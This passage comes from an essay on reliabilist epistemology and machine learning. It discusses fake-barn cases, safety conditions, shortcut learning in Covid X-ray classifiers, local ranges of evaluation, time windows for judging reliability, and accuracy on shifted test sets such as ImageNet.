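A better reply is that Henry's travels, unlike the borders on a map, are not arbitrary. If 30% of the barns and facades he might have looked at this afternoon are in the county, and the rest are elsewhere in the state, where 1,890 of 1,900 are real, then about 73% of his "barn" beliefs would be true. That figure depends on his habits and route rather than on borders. But it also depends on considering this afternoon rather than this year, and on whether his decision to turn into the county counts as something that might have gone differently. The reply rules out some sets of cases, such as every barn on the continent for a man on an afternoon drive,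 but it still leaves more than one to choose from.

A reliabilist might also say that the facades matter only for knowledge, and that Henry's justification depends on how well his method works over a wider range of cases. David Henderson and Terence Horgan have used variants of the barn example to separate such ranges. Brandom can still ask why the wider range should stop where it does.

### Doubts about the barns

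The argument is somewhat weaker if Henry does know that he sees a barn. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues tested a version of the case on 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. In this version, a tornado has destroyed most of the houses in an area, and the townspeople have put up house facades so that tourists will keep visiting. Gerald points at a surviving house and says that it is a house. Participants rated whether he knows this, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows").

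Among the 169 people who correctly answered two comprehension questions, the average rating for the house was 4.11 if Gerald had not yet passed any facades and 4.51 if he had passed many. The difference was not statistically significant, and both averages are on the "Knows" side of the scale. For a cow, which had no fakes, the averages were 5.05 and 5.19. So the facades seem to make people only a little less willing to attribute knowledge. People over 30 gave lower ratings for the house than younger people did, but according to *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, later attempts to find an age effect failed. Professional epistemologists asked about cases modelled on the barns have also tended to attribute knowledge.

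Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the concept of knowledge may not have stably implied that Henry lacks knowledge until certain philosophical traditions shaped it. If so, the example is a weak foundation for a theory of knowledge, but it still illustrates risk well. Even someone who insists that Henry knows would not bet that the next thing he calls a barn in that county is one, because nine in ten such judgments would be wrong.

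### Safety

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard each defended a general rule in place of the list of relevant alternatives. Under this rule, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) defines safety using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A belief is safe if it is true in every world where the person holds it and that differs from the actual world by less than some small amount. Henry's belief is unsafe if there is a close world in which he looks at a facade and takes it for a barn.

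An older condition, sensitivity, requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Sensitivity and safety can give opposite results. The father's belief that the animals are not disguised mules is not sensitive, because he would still hold it if they were. But if the zoo is honest, no close world contains a disguised mule, so the belief is safe. On a safety theory he can know both that the animals are zebras and that they are not disguised mules, so this example does not require giving up the principle that Dretske rejected.

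A reliable method can produce an unsafe belief. Someone who holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery, and believes before the draw that it will lose, uses a method that is right 999,999 times in a million. But the ticket would win if only a few balls fell differently, and if a world where that happens counts as close, the belief is unsafe. A belief can also be safe when the method is unreliable in other cases. A classifier that classifies only 70% of night photographs correctly may be right about every close-up of a dog and every similar image it could easily have received. Its "dog" output for a close-up then supports a safe belief.

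To demand safety is in effect to demand 100% reliability over a small set of cases, those close to the actual one. Closeness therefore determines which cases count, as weights determine how much each case counts in a statement of reliability, and someone has to specify it too. Distance between pixel values is not an adequate measure. Vandenburgh imagines a hacker who replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of one that a sick patient's scan would have produced. The distance between the copy and the sick patient's X-ray is zero, but a great deal about the world would have to change to get from one situation to the other.

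### The Covid X-ray classifier

Vandenburgh uses safety to argue that an accurate model can justify its users' beliefs without giving them knowledge. His main example comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of models that detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected patients came from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The collections differed in ways unrelated to the disease, such as how much space appeared above the patient's shoulders. A model could therefore raise its test score by learning to recognise which collection an image came from.

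The argument has four steps:

1. Users of a highly accurate model can be justified in believing its outputs, because most of those beliefs will be true.
2. Knowledge requires more, because the belief must be right for the right reason and must not be one that could easily have been false.
3. A model that relies on features unconnected with the disease does not meet this requirement, even if it is accurate.
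4. People should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

So accuracy is not enough for trust. Vandenburgh compares the X-ray classifier with a stopped clock, which shows the right time twice a day by luck. But reading clocks is a good method, and someone who reads a stopped one is just unlucky in their surroundings. The classifier's method itself relies on luck, so he prefers to compare it with bare statistical evidence.

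In a standard example, a bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. A court that blamed Blue Bus in every such case would be right about 80% of the time, but that percentage has no direct connection with who caused this crash. The accuracy of some models is just as unconnected to the individual case. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient's scan "healthy" is 98% accurate without using any information from the scans.

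### Must a user know?

Vandenburgh supports the fourth step, which is the most demanding, with the view that people should not believe something, act on it or stop inquiring into it unless they know it. The bus case makes this view attractive, because most people think a court that has only the 80% figure should look for a witness before making anyone pay.

Hospitals often have to decide whether to isolate a patient before they know whether the patient is infected. Suppose that isolating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, failing to isolate an infected one does 20, and the other two outcomes do none. Isolation then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of infection is above 1/21, or about 5%. An output that raised the probability to 80% would be more than enough to justify isolation, even if its connection with the disease were purely statistical. A doctor can act on 80%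 confidence without believing outright that the patient is infected.

Vandenburgh partly allows for this by defining trust in a model as treating its output as sufficient for belief, and he recognises that some users treat the output as only one factor in a decision. Requiring knowledge is therefore plausible for a court, or for a hospital that would record a diagnosis and order no further tests, but much less plausible for decisions that people ordinarily base on probabilities.

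He also argues that nobody should trust a person who says what they know 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. That seems right, but such a person is also dishonest, and it is hard to tell how much of the distrust comes from the dishonesty.

### Does an irrelevant feature make an output unsafe?

The third step does not hold without exception, and Vandenburgh gives a counterexample himself. Let x be 1 if the patient is infected and 0 otherwise, and let y be an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1. A model computes

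z = x + 0.3xy

and outputs "infected" if z is above 0.5. For an infected patient, z is 1 when y = 0 and 1.3 when y = 1. For an uninfected patient, z is 0 either way. The irrelevant feature changes z but never the output, which is always correct. A tool that highlights influential features might well flag y, and a user who took this as proof of unsafety would be mistaken.

A different model might compute z = 0.4x + 0.6y with the same cut-off. For an infected patient with y = 1, z is 1 and the output is correct. For an uninfected patient with y = 1, z is 0.6 and the output is wrong. Whether the correct output was safe depends on whether an uninfected patient with y = 1 is a close possibility.

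In the X-ray case it probably is, because once a hospital scans all its patients on the same machine, the space above the shoulders depends on how each patient stands, and a healthy patient can easily stand in the "Covid" position. DeGrave and colleagues gave the models artificial images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the models did worse on them. But this makes only some outputs unsafe. If the lungs alone determine the output for nineteen patients in twenty, and the spacing changes it for the twentieth, the model may well give safe outputs for the nineteen. Safety is a property of individual outputs, so a shortcut in the model does not rule out knowledge in every case.

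In other cases the misleading combination is remote. Vandenburgh discusses a model that classifies birds as gulls or warblers by whether the background contains water. He counts its correct "gull" outputs as unsafe because one could swap the gull for a warbler and leave the water. If warblers hardly ever appear over water where the camera is, it is not obvious why this swap is a close possibility.

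His own treatment of another example suggests that it isn't. In that example, a Covid detector also outputs "Covid" for patients with SARS, a related disease. He says the model's outputs may be safe where SARS is very rare, but even a correct "Covid" output is unsafe where SARS is common, because the patient could easily have been a SARS patient. He suggests that a possibility is close if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. By that rule, the correct "gull" outputs are safe wherever warblers over water are rare enough, even though the model is still right for the wrong reason. So being right for the right reason is a separate requirement from being safe from error, and safety alone does not explain what is wrong with a shortcut that nearly always works.

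The threshold also makes safety depend on how errors are divided among diseases. If the threshold is 5% and 20% of a hospital's "Covid" outputs are for patients who have SARS, every "Covid" output is unsafe. If the 20% is instead split evenly among ten diseases, each accounts for only 2% of the outputs, so none reaches the threshold and all the correct outputs count as safe, although the error rate is the same. Adding up all the errors before applying the threshold would fix this. Safety would then amount to a low error rate among that hospital's "Covid" outputs, which is a measure of reliability on a local distribution.

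### What could easily have been different?

There are several things one could vary when asking whether a model's output could easily have been wrong.

The most obvious thing to vary is the input. A patient might have stood a little to the left, or a photographer might have pressed the button a second later. For language models, researchers vary the wording of the prompt. Deliberate attacks are a special case. An attacker can sometimes change a classifier's output by altering a single pixel, but Vandenburgh argues that knowledge does not require resistance to every such attack, just as people can learn from what others tell them even though convincing liars exist. An attack becomes a close possibility when somebody is likely to attempt it, which is more often the case for images that strangers upload to a website than for scans that never leave a hospital's own system.

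One could also vary the place. A model that works in one hospital may fail in another with more SARS patients. Whether this counts against a diagnosis made in the first hospital depends on whether the patient, or the model, could easily have been in the second. It may count if the two hospitals share a waiting list, but if the second is on another continent, its patients seem as irrelevant as the facades in Sweden.

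Third, one could vary the model. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), trained the same kinds of model repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting values. The models scored nearly the same on held-out data but behaved differently on shifted data. For example, classifiers for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test. A developer then can't use the held-out score to choose among them.

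Suppose a developer trained ten such models and released one at random. For a certain infected patient, seven of the ten would output "Covid" and three would output "no Covid". The user has one of the seven and correctly believes that the patient has Covid. On the definition above, the other three models don't count against this belief, because they would have led the user to a different one, and the belief that the patient has Covid is true whichever model the developer released. The difficulty is similar to the one with 2 × 2 = 4, which is true however bad the method used to reach it. Someone who thinks the user was lucky needs a broader condition, requiring that the user's way of answering the question could not easily have produced a false answer.

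Even on the broader condition, it is debatable whether the other nine models count. Someone who reads a good thermometer knows the temperature even if the factory has made some bad ones. Many people would hesitate to say so if the thermometer had been drawn from a box in which three in ten were faulty. The ten models are more like the box, at least if the developer had no better reason to release this one than any of the others. Testing the released model on images from the user's own camera would change that, just as checking the thermometer would. Comparing the ten models' outputs also helps, because disagreement is a sign that the released model may be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, since all ten may have learned the same shortcut.

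### Who or what makes an alternative relevant?

Goldman described two answers to the question of which alternatives are relevant. On the first, the believer's circumstances determine a single correct set. On the second, they do not, and which alternatives people take seriously depends partly on the conversation they are having. For example, after a lecture on Descartes's evil demon, a speaker may deny that Henry knows anything about barns. Goldman was attracted to the second answer but officially stayed neutral.

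The second answer is close to contextualism, which Schaffer and Knobe describe as roughly the view that what it takes for a claim to knowledge to be true can differ between conversations. In their example, Ann and Ben say in different contexts that Keith knows the bank will be open tomorrow, and Ann's statement may seem true while Ben's seems false. Colaço and colleagues note that other philosophers think knowledge depends on the stakes, meaning how bad a mistake would be for the believer.

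In a hypothetical ward, one in 1,000 of the classifier's "Covid" outputs is for a patient with SARS. One doctor uses an output to choose a bed, and a second uses the same output to decide on a drug that could kill someone with SARS. If knowledge depends partly on what is at stake for the person, the first doctor may know that the patient has Covid while the second does not. For a contextualist, the answer depends instead on who is talking about the doctors, so a colleague arranging beds may truly say that both know, and a safety inspector may truly say that neither does. Someone who thinks that only the circumstances matter must give the same answer for both doctors, because they have the same patient and the same output.

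All of them can agree that the figure is one in 1,000. Once someone has chosen to count by ward rather than by hospital or city, the figure is a fact about the environment, and the hospital can measure it. But how rare an error must be before a doctor may ignore it depends on what the doctor is about to do, not on this figure. Brandom was therefore right that the facts about Henry and his surroundings do not settle the matter alone, though they restrict what a sensible person can conclude. If a hospital published the SARS figure for each ward, each doctor could apply their own limit.

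## Local, global and normal ranges of evaluation

Once a type of process has been chosen, a range of evaluation is the set of cases of that type over which one computes its reliability. Brandom's county, state, country and continent are four ranges of evaluation for one type. For the user of the dog classifier, the type might be believing whatever this classifier outputs. The range could be every grid of pixels a file can hold, every photograph people take, the photographs they submit to this classifier, or only images much like the one being classified.

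Reliabilists have written far more about types than about ranges, and many seem to assume that every case of the type counts, at least in the believer's own world. In 2023 Stefan Buijsman used AI systems to argue against this assumption:

1. A user can sometimes be justified in believing an AI system's output while knowing little beyond the output itself.
2. Over all possible inputs, virtually every such system is unreliable.
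3. No acceptable way of typing the process puts the good cases in one type and the bad cases in another.
4. So, if justification depends on reliability, it must depend on reliability over only some of the cases within a type.

Buijsman means the conclusion to apply to every way of forming beliefs. He chose AI systems because their accuracy is easy to measure and because they can be unreliable overall but reliable locally. Human testimony is a less convenient example because people sometimes lie but probably tell the truth more often.

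### Overturned buses and misclassified faces

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from image classifiers of the late 2010s. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested one on vehicles in different poses. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter in their usual positions with complete confidence, but when they rotated the vehicles, it labelled a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute, an overturned school bus as a snowplough and an overturned fire engine as a bobsled. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses. Other researchers collected unaltered photographs that cause similar mistakes, such as one of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel, which a classifier labelled as a banana.

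Newer classifiers may do better on these pictures, but the premise requires only that they still fail on some large set of inputs. Buijsman suggests images of random static, which a classifier is bound to get wrong if none of its labels fits them.

The 97% figure also gives every pose equal weight, although few buses lie on their sides. So a system can be reliable on the inputs it receives even if it is unreliable across possible inputs. A reliabilist who counts only actual uses, one of the two options Goldman mentioned in 1979, can ignore poses that the system never receives.

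Face classification is a better example for Buijsman's purpose. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found that software for classifying faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men and 65.3% accurate for the group with the lowest accuracy. Suppose a company uses such software on a population with 60% of faces from the first group and 40% from the second. Its accuracy over actual uses is then 85.5%. A reliabilist who sets the threshold at 90% would have to say that none of its outputs justifies a belief, even though it is about 99% accurate for most of the faces it classifies. Anyone who thinks the outputs about those faces do justify belief needs to evaluate reliability over a smaller range.

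Buijsman points out that AI systems often outperform people within a limited domain. For example, a simple model can price the kinds of house in its training data better than people can, but other kinds worse. In one experiment, however, people who did not know how such models work relied on the model more for the kinds it had not been trained on. Users like these cannot tell which domain they are in, so a reader who thinks Norman the clairvoyant is unjustified will probably say the same about them. The argument is therefore addressed to people who already accept reliabilism.

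### Is this just another way of choosing a type?

A user who sees only the word "dog" has the same evidence and goes through the same mental steps whatever the image shows. Typing by evidence, by algorithm or by everyday category therefore puts all these cases in one type. Typing by every statistically relevant feature would separate them, but it would leave only two types, one for true beliefs and one for false ones. This is Buijsman's argument for the third premise, and it holds only for users who know very little. Someone who knows that the image was taken at night has different evidence, so typing by evidence separates night photographs without a theory of ranges.

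Narrowing the type and restricting the range can give the same success rate, but they need different justifications. The night photographs within the type "believing this classifier" are the same images as all the cases of the type "believing this classifier at night", so the success rate is 70% either way. A type has to describe how the person formed the belief, so darkness that the user cannot see does not justify narrowing it. Facts about the image can, however, justify restricting the range.

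Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, defends a similar distinction. Even if someone solved the generality problem and showed that the relevant type for a certain belief is visual experience in bad lighting, it would still be unclear whether that type's reliability depends on all its past instances, on future ones too, or only on recent ones.

### Which worlds count?

Most of the debate about ranges has been about which possible worlds to include. The new evil demon problem made that choice seem urgent. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* begins with the facts that people are justified in taking their perceptual experiences at face value, unless they have reason not to, and that doing so reliably leads to true beliefs. Reliabilists think the second fact helps explain the first. But a brain in a vat could have the same experiences as an ordinary person and be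 wrong about everything around it. Many philosophers judge that its beliefs would still be justified, even though its perception would be unreliable.

In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring reliability in normal worlds, those that fit our general beliefs about our own. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so the beliefs of a brain in a vat count as justified. By 2009 he strongly favoured a different view, on which a process justifies beliefs in any world if it is reliable in the actual world. When Frise asked him, Goldman said that he changes his mind about which version is right.

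Neither version helps the user of the classifier much, because our general beliefs about the world are compatible with infrared cameras and overturned buses, and any normal world will contain both family albums and wildlife footage. Buijsman notes that someone who has settled which worlds count must still decide which cases within them count.

### Athena and Fortuna

Henderson and Horgan (2006) argue in *Transglobal Reliabilism* that justification requires transglobal reliability, meaning reliability across a very wide range of environments compatible with people's experience.

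They support this with another story about barn facades. Every yellow building in the district is a real barn, and none of the facades are yellow. Athena has seen many barns and judges by their general look, so the facades fool her. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes that every yellow building is a barn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the district contains 10 yellow barns and 90 red facades. Athena takes all 100 for barns and is right 10% of the time. Fortuna takes only the yellow ones for barns and is right every time. The next district has 100 red barns and 20 yellow houses, so all of Athena's "barn" beliefs there are true and all of Fortuna's are false. Henderson and Horgan judge that Athena is justified in both places and Fortuna in neither. Evaluating reliability over the first district alone reverses their verdicts there, while evaluating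 it over a range of many different environments supports them.

"Wide" is hard to define, though. Henderson and Horgan acknowledge that there are infinitely many possible environments, so "most" of them cannot be defined by counting. They also know of no way to measure how much of the space of environments a given set takes up.

Peter Graham objects that the requirement is too strong. Some birds recognise a mate only by the colour of its beak, which works where they live but would fail in many other environments. He thinks such perception can still justify a belief. On his view, Fortuna's problem is that her rule works by luck, which is different from being reliable only locally. She would still have been right about yellow buildings if she had driven down another lane in the district, but she came to have the rule by luck.

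This objection matters for trained models because, like the birds, they depend on cues from a particular environment. If justification required transglobal reliability, hardly any model's output could justify a belief. If Graham is right, we have to work out which models resemble the birds and which resemble Fortuna.

### Conditions that made the process what it is

Graham's own theory, in *Epistemic Entitlement*, starts from the function of a process. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helps to explain why animals still have hearts. Likewise, a belief-forming process has the function of reliably producing true beliefs if producing them reliably helps to explain why the process has persisted. A believer is entitled to a belief when such a process produces it while working normally. The process has to be reliable in normal conditions, which for Graham are the conditions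 in which it acquired its function.

A trained classifier seems to have such a function. Natural selection is the most familiar source of these functions, but Graham (2014) also counts trial-and-error learning as a source in *Warrant, Functions, History*. A trained network has its parameters partly because they gave correct labels during training.

Plantinga's theory of warrant also requires a suitable environment, meaning one like that for which the believer's faculties were designed. (Plantinga, who is a theist, thought God could have been the designer.)

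The two theories have different implications when a classifier works perfectly but is given an infrared image of a kind it was not trained on. If we extend Plantinga's condition to machines, the output lacks warrant because the environment is unsuitable. Graham, by contrast, holds that a process can work normally outside normal conditions, and that this is why a brain in a vat can have warranted beliefs. Applied to the classifier, his theory suggests that the user is entitled to believe the output, however often the classifier is wrong about infrared images. That result may be attractive for the brain, which has no other evidence to go on, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to use the classifier with an infrared camera.

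Both theories also need someone to say what the normal or intended environment of a trained model is. Buijsman considers several answers.

Normal conditions could be defined as those sufficiently similar to the training examples, but a dataset can leave out things that everyone considers normal. In one study, a few pieces of black and white tape on a stop sign led a classifier to read it as a speed limit sign, and its training data contained no image like that. A dataset can also differ from any real environment. A face dataset may consist mainly of white men, although no human society does. Young birds' way of recognising a parent works as it should in the nest, but there may be no place that corresponds to the dataset. Buijsman argues that such data misrepresent the normal environment and so cannot define it.

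Setting the range by the designers' intentions gives a sensible result for stop signs, because the designers of a self-driving car intend it to read them in ordinary traffic, including signs with tape on them. But a system may fall far short of what its designers hoped for, or exceed it. Buijsman thinks the developers of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably set out to build a larger version of their previous model and were surprised by how many tasks it could do. It would be odd if its answers on those tasks could not justify a belief merely because nobody had planned for them.

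The normal range covers what people ordinarily call normal, or the inputs a system typically receives. Most faces are normal in the everyday sense, and the gender classifiers were meant for everyone. Their accuracy over that range is mediocre, which hides how well they do for white men.

The last objection is the weakest. A defender of normal conditions can accept that a success rate of 85.5% over normal faces is too low and conclude that the outputs do not justify belief. Buijsman prefers a smaller range because he already judges that outputs about the best-served group are justified. But he also insists that one must choose the range without looking at where the process succeeds. He can consistently hold both positions only if a criterion other than success picks out the smaller range.

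### Similar contents

Buijsman's answer is to restrict the range by the content of the belief and by similarity to the actual input.

Content matters because a classifier may be good with some labels and bad with others. Buijsman cites Wong and colleagues, who found in 2021 that image classifiers did well on teapots, cats and hammers and badly on screens and printers. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for a user who gets the output "printer". Buijsman's range for the belief that an image contains a dog includes both the images for which the classifier outputs "dog" and the images that contain a dog. The range therefore includes false positives, where the classifier outputs "dog" and there is none, and misses, where there is a dog and it outputs "no dog".

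Statisticians measure these errors separately. Palermos, in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, argues that epistemologists should too, because "mostly produces true beliefs" is ambiguous between several measures. Two of them are:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

Precision is the share of "dog" outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of dogs that the classifier finds. In one of Palermos's examples, 18 of 100 items have a given property. A test correctly identifies nine of the 18 and wrongly includes one of the other 82. Its precision is 9/10 (90%), but its recall is 9/18 (50%).

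This example is a problem for Buijsman's range, which would contain the nine true positives, the one false positive and the nine misses. He assumes that reliability is the simple ratio of true beliefs to all beliefs, which here is 9/19, or about 47%. A user with a positive output would then be unjustified in believing it, although nine in ten such outputs are correct. The nine misses give no reason to doubt a positive output, because the output in those cases was negative.

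Palermos handles misses better by letting the measure depend on what the person wants to know. An art collector who wants to be sure that one painting is a Picasso before buying it needs high precision. If she wants to identify all the Picassos on the market, she needs high recall as well. A user who wonders whether one "dog" output is correct should look at precision, and a warden who has to find every stray in a park should also look at recall.

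Palermos concedes that recall may not be enough even for the warden. He imagines a test that finds 10 of 11 cats but also labels 90 of 1,090 other animals as cats. Its recall is 91%, but only one in ten of its "cat" outputs is correct, and someone who relied on it could hardly claim to know that the cats it found are cats.

### Similar inputs

Buijsman's other restriction limits the range to inputs that differ only a little from the actual one. The range for a white man's face consists mainly of similar faces, on which the gender classifier is accurate. The classifier is much less accurate on the faces in the range for a Black woman's face, so it can justify one user's belief and not another's.

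Buijsman's requirement resembles safety, which also concerns close cases. But safety allows no errors in those cases, while Buijsman requires only a high success rate over a set of cases he expects to be larger. He also treats closeness as a relation between inputs, so a similar face counts even if the user could not easily have submitted it.

As an example of a measure, he cites a weighted Manhattan distance that Wachter and colleagues used in 2017 to explain automated decisions. It adds up the differences between two inputs, feature by feature, after dividing each difference by that feature's typical spread:

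distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ is the value of feature k for one input and x′ₖ is its value for the other. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the feature's values in some reference set and the median of those values. Dividing by MADₖ keeps a feature measured in large numbers, such as income, from outweighing one measured in small numbers, such as age.

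Suppose we describe photographs by their brightness, from 0 to 100, and the distance to the animal in metres. Five reference photographs have brightness values of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 100. The median is 60, the differences from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 40, and the median difference is 10. The animals are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 metres away, which gives a median of 3 and a median difference of 2. The user's image has a brightness of 30 and an animal 4 metres away. Its distances from three test images are:

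| Test image | Brightness | Metres | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 3 | 5/10 + 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 0/10 + 6/2 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 4 | 40/10 + 0/2 | 4 |

If the range includes everything within a distance of 2, only image A counts.

### What the distance leaves open

Someone had to choose brightness and metres as the features and 2 as the limit. Comparing raw pixels would avoid having to choose features, but it measures similarity poorly, as the shifted photograph showed.

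The reference set is also a choice. If the five photographs had been a mix of day and night shots, the median difference in brightness might have been 40 instead of 10. Image C would then be at a distance of 1 and would count, even though neither it nor the user's image had changed. The formula depends on how much brightness varies within a collection of cases, so anyone who uses it has to specify that collection.

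A more basic difficulty is that distance selects inputs but does not determine how often each answer is correct for them. From the road, a papier-mâché facade looks just like a barn, so the distance between what Athena sees in the two cases is zero, and the share of facades in her range depends on how common they are. Buijsman accepts this when he discusses her. If the district is large and varied enough to fill her range, she is unjustified, though perhaps not to blame. If it is small, ordinary barns elsewhere outweigh the facades and she is justified. The range must therefore include frequencies as well as distances, which makes it a distribution, so his proposal is best understood as advice about which distribution to choose.

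The size of the range also matters. If it is too small, containing only 2 × 2 for example, adding two numbers would count as a 100% reliable way to multiply them. If it is too large, it will include cardboard cut-outs when we evaluate how a chick recognises its parent by the red spot on the parent's beak. Buijsman wants a range that is reasonably large but not too large, and offers no rule for finding it.

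One of his reasons for limiting the chick's range also conflicts with what he says about Fortuna. He would include beaks of slightly different shapes but not beaks with a green spot, partly because the chick relies on the red. By that reasoning, we should test a classifier that relies on leashes only with dogs on leashes, and test Fortuna only with yellow barns. Yet he expects Fortuna's range to include barns of other colours, which is partly why she counts as unjustified. His other reason, that parents with green spots are not a plausible variation, is more consistent, since red barns and dogs without leashes clearly are plausible. But judging which variations are plausible largely means judging how likely they are, so this too requires a view about the distribution.

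Buijsman adds that success within the range must not be an accident, and he agrees with Graham that a process's history can make its success non-accidental. For a model, that history is its training. He leaves a full account of this for later work, but it is badly needed. Fortuna learned her rule from a single yellow barn, which could be considered a very small training set. A classifier that learned from ten thousand albums to look for leashes has had much more training, and its success on leashed dogs is certainly not an accident. Whether the classifier is more like the birds or more like Fortuna depends on how much training is enough and whether the training has to involve the right cue.

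He also sets aside how long a period to consider, users' mental states, and whether worse errors should count for more. The severity of errors would matter a great deal to the doctor whose drug could kill a patient with SARS. Despite these gaps, the argument for some local range seems sound to me if one accepts reliabilism and thinks that the outputs about faces the system handles well justify belief.

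### Reliability over time

Before the pandemic, companies' models predicted demand for products well enough to plan stock. In 2020 people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks, and the forecasts became very inaccurate. Fraud detectors had a similar problem because they treated sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, and many honest customers were now making them. The unchanged models became less reliable because the buying patterns they had learned no longer held.

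Frise argues that reliabilists have rarely said which period counts when judging reliability, and that each answer has implausible consequences. He describes five possible periods. To see how they differ, suppose a forecasting model makes 1,000 forecasts a month. It gets 950 right each month for 24 months, then 300 right each month for the next six months, during a crisis. Suppose also that the threshold for reliability is 90%.

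| Frise's name | What has to be good enough | Reliable in month 12? | Reliable in month 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The record to date, at every time from the first forecast on | No | No |
| Opportune | The record up to one fixed date, here the end of month 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Period | The record between two fixed dates, here months 25 to 30 | No | No |
| Historical | The record up to the month in question | Yes | Yes |
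| Proximate | The record close to the time in question, here that month | Yes | No |

Under the enduring window, a forecast from month 12 counts as unreliable because of mistakes made more than a year later. The historical window responds slowly to the crisis. After one month of it, the model has been right 23,100 times out of 25,000, or 92.4%, and the share does not fall below 90% until the third month. Only the proximate window gives the answers most people would want.

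Frise rejects it anyway, for reasons that partly apply to the other windows too. First, a single belief can make too much difference. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 forecasts right in a month, it is reliable, but one more error would have made it unreliable and all 1,000 beliefs based on it unjustified. Second, a process near the threshold may cross it repeatedly. Frise imagines Maria, who watches the sun go down and keeps forming the belief that it is still setting. Her belief could switch from justified to unjustified and back again from moment to moment, because of other people's mistakes that she has never heard of.

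These objections are serious for a theory that must call each belief justified or unjustified. Frise argues that making the threshold vague does not help much, because one belief could still move a process across the edge of the vague region. But someone who reports a success rate instead of a verdict can largely avoid these objections. One more mistake changes the forecasting model's rate from 90% to 89.9%, so a user's confidence need hardly change.

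Frise also objects that reliabilists could deduce too much about the future. Suppose that the window includes the distant future, and that most people will one day live attached to machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Most perceptual beliefs would then be false in the long run, so perception would be unreliable even now. Anyone who accepts this version of reliabilism and is sure that perception justifies beliefs can therefore deduce that no such future will come about. Frise thinks it absurd that anyone could learn this by reasoning alone. This is a strong argument against windows that reach far into the future, but it has much less force for a forecasting model, because nobody is sure in advance that its forecasts will always justify belief.

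The evaluator must still choose how long a proximate window should be. A short window reveals a change sooner but contains fewer outputs, so it gives a less precise success rate.

Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, raises the separate question of where a process begins. Someone who travels from Michigan to a friend's flat in New York completes several journeys with the same last step, including the walk from the subway and the whole trip. If they are good at finding their way on foot but bad at catching planes, they can reliably complete the walk but not the whole trip. Similarly, a belief can be the end of several overlapping processes.

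Weatherson's main example has the same structure as Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge. Reading the display, believing it and concluding that it was accurate each seem reliable, but together they amount to checking a device by trusting it, which is not reliable. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process ends in it, and unjustified whenever an unreliable one does, then the final belief is both justified and unjustified. Weatherson thinks reliabilists will find this problem hard to escape, though he does not consider it a refutation of reliabilism.

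A classifier's measured reliability also depends on where in the process the evaluation starts. Suppose an app crops every photograph before passing it to a dog classifier, and the crop removes the dog from one in ten of the photographs that contain one. If the classifier outputs "dog" for 95% of the cropped images that contain a dog and 5% of those that don't, it will output "dog" for only 86% of the original photographs that contained one. A developer who tests the classifier on already cropped images will measure the 95%, but someone using the app to identify a dog depends on the whole process, including the crop.

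## Measuring performance on shifted test sets

To find out how well the dog classifier handles a wildlife camera's images, a user can label a few hundred of them by hand and score the classifier on those. This measures performance on the distribution the user cares about, so the result doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the bounds on transfer between distributions. But a company with a thousand customers can't label images from every customer's camera. Its developers will more likely gather labelled images from several sources, train on some and test on the rest, hoping that the held-out sources resemble the places where customers will use the classifier.

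### Average, worst group and gap

Suppose the developers train on family albums and test on three wildlife cameras. The classifier correctly labels 92% of images from a garden camera, 81% from a forest camera and 70% from a night-only camera. Its average accuracy is 81% if each camera counts equally, but about 73% if the night camera supplies 80% of the images. Its worst-group accuracy is 70%. The classifier also scores 95% on held-out album images, 14 points above the equally weighted camera average.

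Some of the gap may arise because the images from these three cameras are harder, although people tend to attribute all of it to the shift. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore prefer to compare two models on the same test images. Suppose a second classifier, trained on footage from these three cameras, gets only 87% of their images right because the animals are distant and half hidden. Training on footage from other cameras then accounts for six of the 14 points, and the difficulty of the images for the other eight.

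Koh and colleagues found a real case of this in records of police stops in New York. Models that predicted whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training models on those groups and locations did not reduce the disparities. The researchers concluded that distribution shift was not the cause and that the data for those groups were probably noisier. This distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to collect more training data, but a user deciding whether to rely on the classifier needs the 81% figure regardless of its cause.

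### ImageNet, collected twice

For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr sorted into 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, as similar to the original as they could make it. They used Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

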